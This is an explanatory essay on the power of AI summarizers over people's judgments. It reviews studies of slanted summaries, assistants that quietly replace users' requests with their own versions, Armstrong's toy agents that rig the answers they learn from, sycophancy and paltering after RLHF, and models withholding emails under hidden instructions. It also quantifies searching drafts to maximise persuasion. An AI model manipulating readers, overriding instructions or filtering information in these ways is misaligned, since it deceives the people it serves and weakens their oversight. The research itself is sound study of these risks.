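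The evidence on the default summaries is less solid than it appears in the table. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no reliable effect in any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within them. The deliberately liberal version shifted all three groups by a similar amount.

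Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. The experiment found that the two summarizers' readers formed slightly different opinions, so the choice of summarizer can matter. It can't show which group came closer to the opinions they would have formed from a full history of the strike.

The conservative summaries reliably affected only readers who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced weaker texts. Readers may also have resisted a framing they disagreed with, though it would then be odd that conservatives did not resist the liberal one. Someone using this model could have moved opinion in a liberal direction across the whole sample, but in a conservative direction only among conservatives.

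Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that he had half expected to find no effect. In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he calls the effects modest and thinks they appeared because few people know much about either event. He thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nothing, because people already have firm opinions about the attacks. His explanation fits the idea of constructed preferences, since few readers have a settled view of a strike in 1919. Karell also said small shifts might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

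### Whether readers notice

Readers who see only a summary cannot compare it with the source. In the purchase experiment, people read either the reviews or the summaries, so those who read a summary could not directly tell that the original was less enthusiastic. Researchers can ask readers whether they found a summary useful or trustworthy, as Xu and colleagues did, but the answers are weak evidence of whether readers noticed a slant, since people may trust a slanted summary precisely because they don't notice it. Their participants rated summaries of harms as more useful than summaries of benefits, although the researchers had made both one-sided.

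Better evidence comes from research on writing assistants. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. These people's writing and the opinions they reported afterwards moved toward the assistant's side, and most of them did not notice that the suggestions were skewed. They saw the suggestions one at a time as they wrote and could reject any of them.

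Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied how assistants that remember earlier conversations can alter a user's request when they use that memory to decide what the user "really" wants. Yang collected 118 public reports from users, some of whom described assistants that refused or changed a request because of something said earlier, and then reproduced the pattern in tests on six models. The models generally kept to the position they had formed in the earlier conversation, some by openly resisting the new instruction and others by changing the text they produced.

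In an experiment with 360 participants, fewer people finished the task when the assistant openly resisted, but the letters they sent followed their instructions. When the assistant wrote a letter requesting a suspension instead of a cancellation, nearly as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75.0 percent sent the assistant's version. Of those who sent it, 11 still gave cancellation as their final preference.

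Only those 11 clearly sent a letter that contradicted their own aim. The others may have read the letter and decided that a suspension was better, in which case the assistant persuaded them without making an argument. Some of the 11 may also have noticed the change and thought the letter was close enough to what they wanted. Yang cites other research in which users perceived some kinds of manipulative chatbot behavior as ordinary assistance, which would help explain why users resist an unannounced substitution less than an open refusal.

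A letter should be easier to check than a summary. The senders had an instruction to compare the letter with, and the change concerned its main point. Someone reading a summary of a long file usually doesn't know what to expect in it, so an omission or a shift in tone is harder to spot.

### Summaries of public opinion

Governments and researchers also use AI to summarize many people's views, so that someone else can decide or the group can agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that writes statements on behalf of a group. Members of small groups in the UK each wrote their opinions on a political or social question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted support. The members then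 wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the system's statements to human mediators' by about 56 percent to 44, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The researchers also used numerical measures of meaning to compare the statements with the opinions and criticisms that had gone into them. They found that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority.

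These checks are better than most summaries get, because the people whose opinions the system condensed could judge the result and ask for changes. But their approval does not show that the statement represents their opinions faithfully. The system looked for a statement that members would rank highly, and a vague one that skips the sharpest disagreement might please everyone in the group while misleading a minister who reads it later. Tessler and colleagues did not test whether an outsider would reach the same verdict from the statement as from the original opinions.

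The members' views also tended to move closer together during the process. Mediators generally hope for this, and it may have happened because members thought about other people's reasons. But if a statement helps change the opinions it reports, it can't be judged only by how well people think it fits their final opinions.

The UK government's tool for public consultations, Consult, reads the written answers to a consultation question and proposes a list of themes. Officials check and edit the list, and the tool then assigns each answer to one or more themes. It was first used live in 2025, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures that drew more than 2,000 responses. The UK government compared the tool's sorting with that of officials and reported that the two largely agreed, and that the disagreements made little difference to which themes were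 most common.

This was mainly a check on sorting, and a summary can mislead even when it sorts every answer correctly. Suppose that 1,200 of 2,000 people complain about higher prices and three nurses describe an infection risk that nobody else mentions. The tool could assign all of these answers to the right themes, and the risk would appear at the bottom of the list with 0.15 percent of responses. If the minister treats the list as a ranking of importance, the risk will get little weight, although it may be the strongest consideration in the file. Officials who count themes by hand can make the same mistake.

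The list of themes is the most sensitive part of the process. Officials can correct the themes they see, but they may find it harder to notice a missing one, as people did with the shortened fault tree. A stricter test would have other officials list themes from the raw answers before seeing the tool's list. It would also give the finished summary to one group of decision-makers and a large sample of the original answers to another, then compare their verdicts.

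### Products, facts and values

The experiments covered such different questions that their results need sorting before anyone applies them to value questions. The table shows the main effects as rough percentage-point gaps on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Only the purchase figure was measured directly in this form.

| Question | Comparison | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy a product | Badly altered summary or original review | 32 |
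| Attitude to a health issue | Summary of benefits or of harms | 20 |
| Opinions on strikes and curricula | Liberal or conservative AI summary | 16 |
| Support for health policies | Summary of benefits or of harms | 11 |
| Opinions on strikes and curricula | Default AI summary or Wikipedia | 6 |

Someone deciding whether to buy a headset mostly wants to know whether it is good. The original review is evidence about that, and a summary that turns disappointment into praise gives the shopper false evidence. The 32 points therefore measure how much people rely on testimony about a product more than how easily a summary can shape their values.

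The health questions mix factual beliefs with values. A reader who learns about a harm may change their attitude because their beliefs about the risks have changed, without caring any more or less about health. Support for a policy depends more on values, such as how much risk people should be free to take, but also on those same beliefs. The questions about strikes and curricula are closest to pure value questions. The framing of what happened in Seattle in 1919 changed readers' answers about whether strikes are appropriate today, even though no detail of those events can settle that question.

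On the questions that depend most on values, the gaps run from about 6 to 16 points, close to the 10 to 20 points for rewording a moral question. The effect for products was larger, but the researchers picked extreme summaries only for products, so the difference does not prove that values are harder to move than purchases.

The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* pairs the purchase result with an "alarming 60% hallucination rate". That widely repeated rate came from a separate test, in which Alessa and colleagues asked models whether news items from after their training ended were true. The models had no article to summarize, so the rate is not an estimate of how often AI summaries contain false statements.

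Of the experiments on readers, only the purchase study compared people who read an AI summary with people who read the original text. The hardest decision its participants had to make was which headset or radio to buy.

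## How much power a summarizing AI could have

For a given question, decider and length limit, a verdict is *reachable* if at least one summary that fits the limit and contains no false statement would lead the decider to it. The summarizer has some power over the question if several verdicts are reachable, and none if only one is. It has full control only if it can also predict which summary yields which verdict. The definition excludes lies because anyone who can lie unnoticed can reach almost any verdict, so including lies would reveal little about summarizing.

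The earlier example of a proposal with ten considerations shows why prediction matters. Balanced summaries could lead to approval, rejection or a tie, and 28 of the 100 led to approval. A summarizer that wanted approval but knew nothing about the decider's weights would get it 28 percent of the time, while one that knew the weights would get it every time.

A real person might answer differently on another day, so it is better to compare probabilities. If the most favorable true summary gives a 60 percent chance of approval and the least favorable gives 40 percent, the summarizer has considerable influence but cannot guarantee either verdict.

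In a vote, a summarizing AI's power depends on how much support it can shift compared with the margin. A proposal that would lose by 46 to 54 has a margin of eight points, but it needs only a little over four more points to win, because each point it gains is one its opponents lose. Suppose an AI summarizes many proposals whose support under a faithful summary is spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent, and it can add five points to any of them. It can turn a loss into a win only for proposals that start between 45 and 50 percent, or one in eight.

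### What a search through drafts adds

An AI can write hundreds of drafts of a summary, predict how each would affect the verdict, and submit the one with the best predicted effect. The gain depends on how many drafts it writes, how much their effects differ, and how accurate its predictions are.

If the drafts' effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s*, the best of 10 independent drafts is on average about 1.5*s* above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5*s*, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2*s*. But the AI can only predict the effects, so its expected gain is this figure multiplied by the correlation between predicted and real effects. If the correlation is zero, searching is no better than picking a draft at random.

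The table shows the gain in percentage points if *s* is 4 points. The figures are illustrative, since both *s* and the correlations are assumptions.

| Drafts | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Improving prediction soon helps more than adding drafts. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the actual verdicts, an AI would need nearly 600 drafts to match what it could achieve with ten drafts and perfect prediction.

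The calculation also assumes that the drafts are independent. A hundred drafts that are light edits of ten originals offer little more choice than the ten. It uses a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, but a file contains only so many strong considerations. Once a draft has used them all, further searching gains little. The calculation also measures the gain relative to the average draft, which may itself lean one way.

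An *s* of 4 points would be too high for some questions. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* covers advertisements that American campaigns tested themselves. It reports that the standard deviation of the true effects on vote choice was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in lower-level races in 2020 and 0.3 in that year's presidential race. With 100 advertisements and a correlation of 0.5, a campaign would gain about 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4 points in these three cases. The effects of different framings probably vary more for an unfamiliar value question, because most voters already have a view of the parties. Nobody seems to have measured how much the effects vary across a large set of true summaries of one value question.

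Language models can already predict some effects well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones. The later version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports lower correlations for 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. Choosing between drafts of one summary is probably more like a megastudy, because all the drafts concern the same question and their effects may be similar.

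Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. An AI could still pick the best draft, because doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it would be too confident that the draft was good enough to win. Bickley also warns that a model that refuses to write harmful messages might still help someone pick the most effective ones from a list.

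*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search directly and found smaller gains than those in the table. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations about British politics, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points for open-source models, but by only 0.63 for the developers' most advanced models. The researchers suggest that the advanced models' replies may have been more alike, which left less to choose between.

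By the formula, those gains imply that 100 drafts would add about 3.6 points for the open-source models and 1 point for the advanced ones. The comparison is loose because the system chose among replies one turn at a time, not among whole texts. Still, five points looks optimistic unless the AI deliberately writes very different drafts. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added even less, 0.43 points on average.

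### Steering without ill intent

An AI can start choosing questions by the answers they will bring even if nobody designed it to manipulate people. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how this could happen in *Cake, or death!*.

Armstrong's agent is an AI that has to learn which of two goals is correct. One goal gives it a point for each cake it makes, and the other gives it a point for each death it causes. It assigns each goal a 50% probability of being correct. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which goal is correct, and it loses no points for asking.

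In the simplest design, the agent scores every outcome by an equal mixture of the two goals. Three deaths score 1.5 and one cake scores 0.5. If the agent asks, each of these results is equally likely, so its average score is 1. It can score 1.5 by causing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

A better design scores each outcome by the goal that the programmer's answer would confirm. A cake is then worth 1 after the answer "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 after the answer "death". Asking scores 2 on average, so the agent asks. But if the agent works out in advance that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent treats the goals as equally likely until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids asking and causes three deaths, even though it had worked out the answer.

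Armstrong's solution is a condition he calls "conservation of expected correctness". Nothing the agent does, including not asking, may change how likely it expects each goal to be correct. The agent can still learn from answers, but it can't gain by arranging to get a convenient one.

*Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction) gives the agent more ways to influence the answer. In the model, 100 people called Happy Harry would say "cake" and one called Gory Gertrude would say "death". The agent chooses whom to ask and how many Harrys and Gertrudes there will be among the next 1,000 people. If deaths are easier to produce than cakes, a badly designed agent does best by asking Gertrude. A summarizer usually can't choose who decides, but it can choose the summary they read. If a dull summary would lead them to answer "cake" and a more seductive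 one "death", choosing between the summaries has the same effect as choosing between Harry and Gertrude.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traced the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) worked out a general theory, illustrated by a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine 1.

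If the parents are sure to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*, because only facts about the world determine the result. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing a parent, and the learning is *riggable*. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The choice of parent may then change the career, but the child can't predict how.

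The same three cases arise with summaries, where they correspond to no power, full control, and power without control.

An agent may be able to exploit the process even when it can't make one goal more likely on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. White is the rewarded side half the time either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI could get a convenient verdict on every question without changing the overall share of yes answers, and an auditor who checked only that share would not detect it.

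Unlike most chatbots, these agents learn their goals while acting on them. The closest parallel today would be an AI agent that asks people for instructions mid-task and was trained to finish as many tasks as possible. Such an agent might come to describe the options in a way that makes people choose the easier one. This would happen only if training rewarded it, but nobody would need to have planned it.

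### Training on human approval

Many chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a model that predicts which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. This process favors answers that satisfy the person judging them. A judge who hasn't read the source can reward a summary for being clear and convincing, but can't easily penalize it for leaving something out.

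*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preferences between answers bias the reward, and the model then drifts toward uncritical agreement with users. A summarizer with this tendency would push verdicts toward what the decider already seemed to think. A council member who had spoken in favor of a mine might get a summary that made it look good, while an opponent might get one that made it look bad. Their verdicts would then depend more on their first impressions and less on the file, although the AI would not be promoting a verdict of its own.

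Evidence on misleading but true statements is more worrying. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how often people made poor decisions after using an AI assistant in a marketplace, and estimated how much harm came from each of four habits. One was *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements. RLHF nearly doubled the estimated harm from paltering and made it the most damaging of the four, ahead of unverified claims. Weasel words became less misleading after RLHF.

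A rule against false statements would not prevent paltering, so approval training may increase the influence a summarizer can have without lying. The estimates are less conclusive than a direct experiment, because they come from a regression on the assistants' behavior, and conversations with more paltering may have differed in other ways. They also concern shopping rather than value questions. Neither this evidence nor the work on agreement with users shows that an approval-trained AI steers people toward value judgments that are convenient for the AI.

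### How well current models persuade and manipulate

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It had 6,923 people discuss political issues or a charity donation by text with an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

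On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI models moved people's opinions by about 14 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points. After training against the AI, 43 of the debaters came back and moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

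The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the trained debaters. Limiting the AI to a short summary should remove much of this advantage, since it could not present as many claims. But the AI would still be about as persuasive as a very good debater.

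People also changed their minds without being able to tell which claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Both sets of results may therefore overstate how persuasive an AI could be using only true statements.

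They also come mostly from conversations, whereas a summary is usually a fixed text. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. Larger models may not make fixed texts much more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared messages from 24 models and found that those from the best models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of their size. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that extra skill adds little to the persuasiveness of a single short message.

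An AI that can persuade people won't necessarily mislead them. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six advanced models in 13,590 simulated scenarios. In the scenario most like summarizing, the model sorted 20 emails for a product manager and decided which to pass on. It had hidden instructions that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance.

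The researchers measured how much more often a model withheld important messages on that topic than important messages on other subjects. When the instructions allowed manipulation, the difference was above 25 percentage points for four of the models. Claude hardly ever withheld messages in this way, even with permission, while Llama did so even when the instructions forbade manipulation. The test shows that some models will filter what a person sees for somebody else's benefit, but not that they would do so unprompted, because the hidden instructions supplied the motive.

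A model's behavior in one task was also a poor guide to its behavior in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in a sales conversation. A council choosing a model to summarize planning files therefore could not rely on its clean record in sales conversations.

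### What limits the power

Firm opinions are the best-documented limit on a summarizing AI's power. In *What Campaigns Need to Know*, Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments with real political campaigns. In general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, where voters could recall a settled view of the parties, contact from a campaign almost never persuaded a meaningful number of them. Zaman and colleagues held debates in which one AI argued for a false claim against another that told the truth. The jurors' initial opinions mattered about four times as much as the next most important factor, the incentive to win.

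Knowledge from other sources also helps, but not always by much. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge did not remove the AI's advantage, although these figures do not measure how far the better-informed moved in total.

Time weakened the effect much more. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If months pass between a summary and the vote, other information and second thoughts may undo most of the summary's influence, but they can't protect a council that votes on the evening it receives the summary.

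Deciders can also look in the file for considerations the summary left out. In the example with ten considerations, the most favorable summary gave a total of +6. If the decider finds the omitted objection with a weight of 6, the total falls to zero. If they also find the one with a weight of 5, they reject the proposal. Checking the file therefore reduces the number of verdicts a summarizer can bring about, because some one-sided summaries no longer work.

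However, it matters where the decider looks for more information. Asking the same AI further questions turns the summary into a conversation, and conversations were more persuasive than fixed texts. Reading the file, or asking a person who has read it, can reveal considerations the AI left out.

Finally, shifting a group's average answer is much easier than controlling one person's. Even the AI in the 2026 experiments left most opponents unconvinced. Of the people who initially opposed the position it argued for, 48 percent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

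A small shift in each person's chance of voting yes can decide the outcome in a large group. Suppose a summary raises that chance from 50 to 55 percent, and people decide independently. This gives the summary little control over a single decider, but by majority vote a committee of nine would approve the proposal about 62 percent of the time, and an electorate of 1,001 more than 99 percent of the time. If each voter's chance starts at 40 percent, however, the same five-point increase brings it only to 45 percent, and the electorate will almost certainly still vote no.

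## Putting the same question in several framings

A decider who reads only one summary cannot tell how much it shaped their verdict. Rewording the question and putting it to them again, or to similar people, can give at least a rough answer. This is an invariance check, and the split ballots on Communist reporters and the disease problem were early versions of it. Researchers ran those to study framing in general, whereas a town or court would run one to learn whether a particular verdict depends on a particular summary.

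### Running the check

Suppose a town is about to vote on a plan to drain part of a 100-acre wetland, and the draft summary says that the plan keeps 40 acres. Someone writes a second version, identical except that it says the plan drains 60 acres. If the second version also mentioned the birds, it would be an emphasis framing, and a different verdict might only show that people care about birds.

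Rewording a question can easily add content by accident. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about people who rate AI output, accepts "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as the same question. It rejects the pair "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because completeness is an extra criterion.

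Someone, preferably not the person who wrote the versions, then has to confirm that they are equivalent. The deciders are an obvious choice. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, had 31 students answer nine pairs of problems on a computer, never seeing both versions of a problem in a row. Afterwards the students saw the two versions together and said whether people should treat them the same way. On the disease problem, 65 percent had answered the two versions differently, but only 10 percent thought the versions should be treated differently. Frisch calls this a true framing effect, because the students broke a rule they accepted.

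Another pair of questions asked how much people would pay for a cold beer on a hot beach if a friend bought it from a fancy hotel or from a run-down grocery store. In standard theory, the seller shouldn't matter because the beer is the same. Yet 55 percent of the students gave different prices, and 60 percent said the two cases deserved different treatment. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect. Someone who used the beer problem as an invariance check would accuse people of an inconsistency that most would deny.

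The study was small, and students answered the disease problem on a scale from 1 to 10, so even a slight change could count as a different answer. But asking the deciders takes only a few minutes, and it clearly separated the two problems. It does not settle every dispute about equivalence, because wording can carry information that deciders use without noticing.

The next step is to randomize which version each person reads, or the order in which each person reads both. Otherwise, a difference between the verdicts might only reflect a difference between the readers.

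Whoever runs the check should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Otherwise, they can call any result small or large after seeing it. In a vote, a 5-point difference between framings wouldn't change the outcome if about 60 percent support the wetland plan, but it could if only 52 percent do. For ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest setting the threshold no higher than the smallest difference that would change what happens next. They also suggest measuring how much attentive people's answers vary on clear-cut cases and counting only differences well beyond that variation.

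### Different people or the same people twice

In the simplest design, each of two groups reads a different version of the question, so nobody can adjust an answer to match an earlier one. But the gap between the groups shows only the minimum share of people whom the wording sways. Alternatively, the same people can read both versions.

In LeBoeuf and Shafir's *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), 292 Princeton students answered both versions of the disease problem during an hour-long session, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programs. They also voted twice in a race between two political candidates, about 25 minutes apart. The candidates' policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo each time. Because the order was random, the students' first answers also provide an ordinary comparison between groups.

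| | Disease problem | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice both times | 72% | 62% |
| Switched in the predicted direction | 21% | 22% |
| Switched in the opposite direction | 7% | 16% |
| Gap between groups on first answers | 32 points | 16 points |

LeBoeuf and Shafir say that Frisch found similar proportions for the disease problem in a 1993 study.

If the first answer had no influence on the second, the net change on the disease problem should have been about 32 points, the same as the gap between groups. It was only 14 points (21 minus 7), so counting only the switches would miss more than half of the effect. Some students probably recognized the problem and repeated their earlier choice, although the second version would have swayed them if they had read it first.

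The candidates show the opposite problem. More than a third of the students switched, but nearly as many went against the prediction as with it. Many of them may have had no firm view and might have switched even if the wording had stayed the same. A good check therefore gives some people the same version twice, which LeBoeuf and Shafir did not do. If 30 percent of that group change their answer, compared with 38 percent of the people who see different wordings, then the wording explains little of the switching.

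They measured how much the students enjoy effortful thinking, using a standard questionnaire. The half who enjoyed it more were more consistent (79 versus 65 percent on the disease problem, and 68 versus 56 percent on the candidates). But the wording had swayed their first answers just as much as everyone else's. They were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before, and then stuck to whatever the first version had led them to choose. In a 2002 study, Irwin Levin and colleagues separated the two versions by a week and found no link between enjoyment of thinking and consistency.

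Asking people to justify their choices does not replace showing them a second framing. In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students up to seven problems, each in only one version, and asked half of the students to justify their choices. They ran 28 tests for interactions involving the wording, the justification and the students' enjoyment of thinking. Only one was statistically significant, and in that case the wording had a stronger effect on students who had to give reasons.

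Consistency on one problem also did not predict consistency on the other. In the two-version experiment, 43 percent of the students were consistent on both problems, close to the roughly 45 percent expected if consistency on one were unrelated to consistency on the other. People therefore seem to be consistent on particular questions rather than in general, so a council member who decides consistently about a road scheme could easily be inconsistent about a wetland.

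When people can answer twice, it is probably best to give everyone both versions in random order, as far apart as possible, and to analyze the first answers separately. Those first answers show how strongly the wording sways people who have seen only one version. Comparing each person's two answers then shows how many people contradict themselves.

### When one person's answers conflict

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, but this fails when someone chooses the wetland plan in one framing and rejects it in the other. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious replacement, roughly that option *x* counts as better than option *y* for a person only if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person chooses the plan in one framing and rejects it in another, neither the plan nor its alternative counts as better,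 and an adviser has to accept the ambiguity.

The rule covers every framing, so we need to decide which features of a choice belong to the framing and which belong to the options. Bernheim and Rangel call the framing features *ancillary conditions*, which may affect the choice but which a planner should ignore when judging what is good for the person. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that someone else makes the decision. If a friend buys a car for you, its color means the same to you as if you had bought it yourself, so color belongs to the option. A random number you saw before choosing is part of how you chose, so it belongs to the framing.

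The rule can never produce a cycle like the one that let the council chair pick the winner. Suppose plan A counted as better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A, and the person had to choose from all three. They could not choose A, because they never do when C is available. For the same reason, they could not choose B when A is available, or C when B is available. But people do choose something when they face three plans, so at least one of the rankings must be false.

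The disadvantage is that the rule may leave too few clear preferences to guide a decision. Adding a framing can only remove rankings, so a person tested in twenty framings will have fewer clear preferences than the same person tested in two. An opponent of the wetland plan could add odd framings until some supporters rejected the plan in one of them. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude choice situations that confuse or manipulate people.

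When a person's choices differ between framings, deciding which one to set aside requires a judgment that can't be derived from the choices themselves. In one example, a person prefers one reward when choosing a day ahead and another when choosing on the spot. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the later one because people can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Whoever decides between them also decides what the person "really" prefers, and so has some of the power that asking in several framings was supposed to expose.

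### What one answer per person can reveal

Bernheim and Rangel's rule works best when an analyst knows how the same person would choose in every framing, but in practice most people answer a question only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much an analyst can learn about a group from one answer per person.

In Goldin and Reck's example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Forty percent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 percent allow it when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions.

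1. The framing does not change what people want. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer has different preferences in different seasons, so the season is not a framing. Whether sharing is the default should not affect how much a customer minds sharing.
2. Chance decides who gets which framing, or something as good as chance does. If the company had used opt-in for young customers and opt-out for old ones, the 25-point gap might be due to age.
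3. People who would make the same choice in both framings prefer what they choose. This allows for mistakes that the default causes, but not for mistakes that people would make under either default.
4. The framing pushes everyone it moves in the same direction. Some customers may share only when sharing is the default, but nobody shares only when it is *not* the default.

Under these assumptions, a choice against the default reveals a preference. Customers who share when they have to opt in would also share under opt-out, so they are consistent. Customers who refuse when they have to opt out are consistent too. Because the groups are random, each percentage applies to all customers.

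| Type of customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers sharing, consistent | Shares | Shares | 40% |
| Prefers privacy, consistent | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Shares | 25% |

So 75 percent of customers are consistent deciders, and 40 out of every 75 of them, or about 53 percent, prefer to share. The choices of the remaining 25 percent don't show what they want. If none of them prefers sharing, then 40 percent of all customers prefer it; if all of them do, the figure is 65 percent. The company can't tell from these figures whether most of its customers want to share their data.

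The same method applies to the original disease problem, in which support for the sure program was 72 percent with one wording and 22 percent with the other. Half of the students would then choose the same program under both wordings, and 44 percent of those would prefer the sure program. Among all the students, the share who prefer the sure program could be anywhere from 22 to 72 percent.

The range depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Without it, the share of customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent. On LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem, a quarter of the students who switched did so in the direction the assumption rules out.

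The 53 percent can be treated as an estimate for everyone only if how easily people are swayed is unrelated to what they prefer, and Goldin and Reck think this will often be false. People tend to override a default when the choice matters a lot to them. If those who dislike sharing care about it more than those who like it, opponents will be overrepresented among the consistent customers.

Goldin and Reck suggest two ways to learn about the others. One is to look separately at groups with known characteristics. Suppose, to add an invented detail to their example, that half of the customers are older and half are younger.

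| Customers | Share under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent ones who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older half | 30% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
| Younger half | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| All | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |

Older customers make up half of all customers but 60 percent of the consistent ones, which pulls the overall figure down. If easily swayed customers prefer sharing at the same rate as consistent customers in their age group, about 58 percent of all customers prefer sharing. This estimate depends on that assumption, which may be wrong for reasons unrelated to age.

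The other way is to deliberately make some people easier to sway, for instance by having them memorize a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose 35 percent of these distracted customers share under opt-in and 72 percent under opt-out. The consistent sharers have fallen from 40 to 35 percent, and the consistent refusers from 35 to 28 percent. The distraction has therefore made another 12 percent of customers follow the default, and 5 in 12 of them prefer sharing. This gives some idea of the preferences of people who are close to being swayed, though customers who follow the default even without the distraction may have different preferences.

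Goldin and Reck applied their methods to records from a company pension plan that enrolled some employees by default and required others to sign up. Most of the consistent employees preferred to be in the plan, and employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer being in it. An estimate based only on the consistent employees would therefore have understated support for the plan.

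One way to settle a dispute over the wording of a referendum question is to give each of two wordings to half of the voters and add up the votes. Goldin and Reck point out that this pulls the result toward 50 percent, because voters who follow the wording split evenly. Suppose a measure needs two-thirds of the vote and gets 52 percent with one wording and 80 percent with the other. It narrowly fails, with a combined 66 percent. But 72 percent of the voters would vote the same way under either wording, and 72 percent of those support the measure, which would be enough to pass it. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting only the consistent voters may be the best option in such cases, although in this example that would leave more than a quarter of the electorate without a say.

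### How many people a check needs

Two random groups will almost never give the same percentage, even if the wording has no effect. The table shows how many people must see each framing for a conventional test, which finds a difference one time in 20 when there is none and detects a real difference of the given size four times in five. These numbers are for opinion that is close to evenly split.

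| Real difference | People per framing |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

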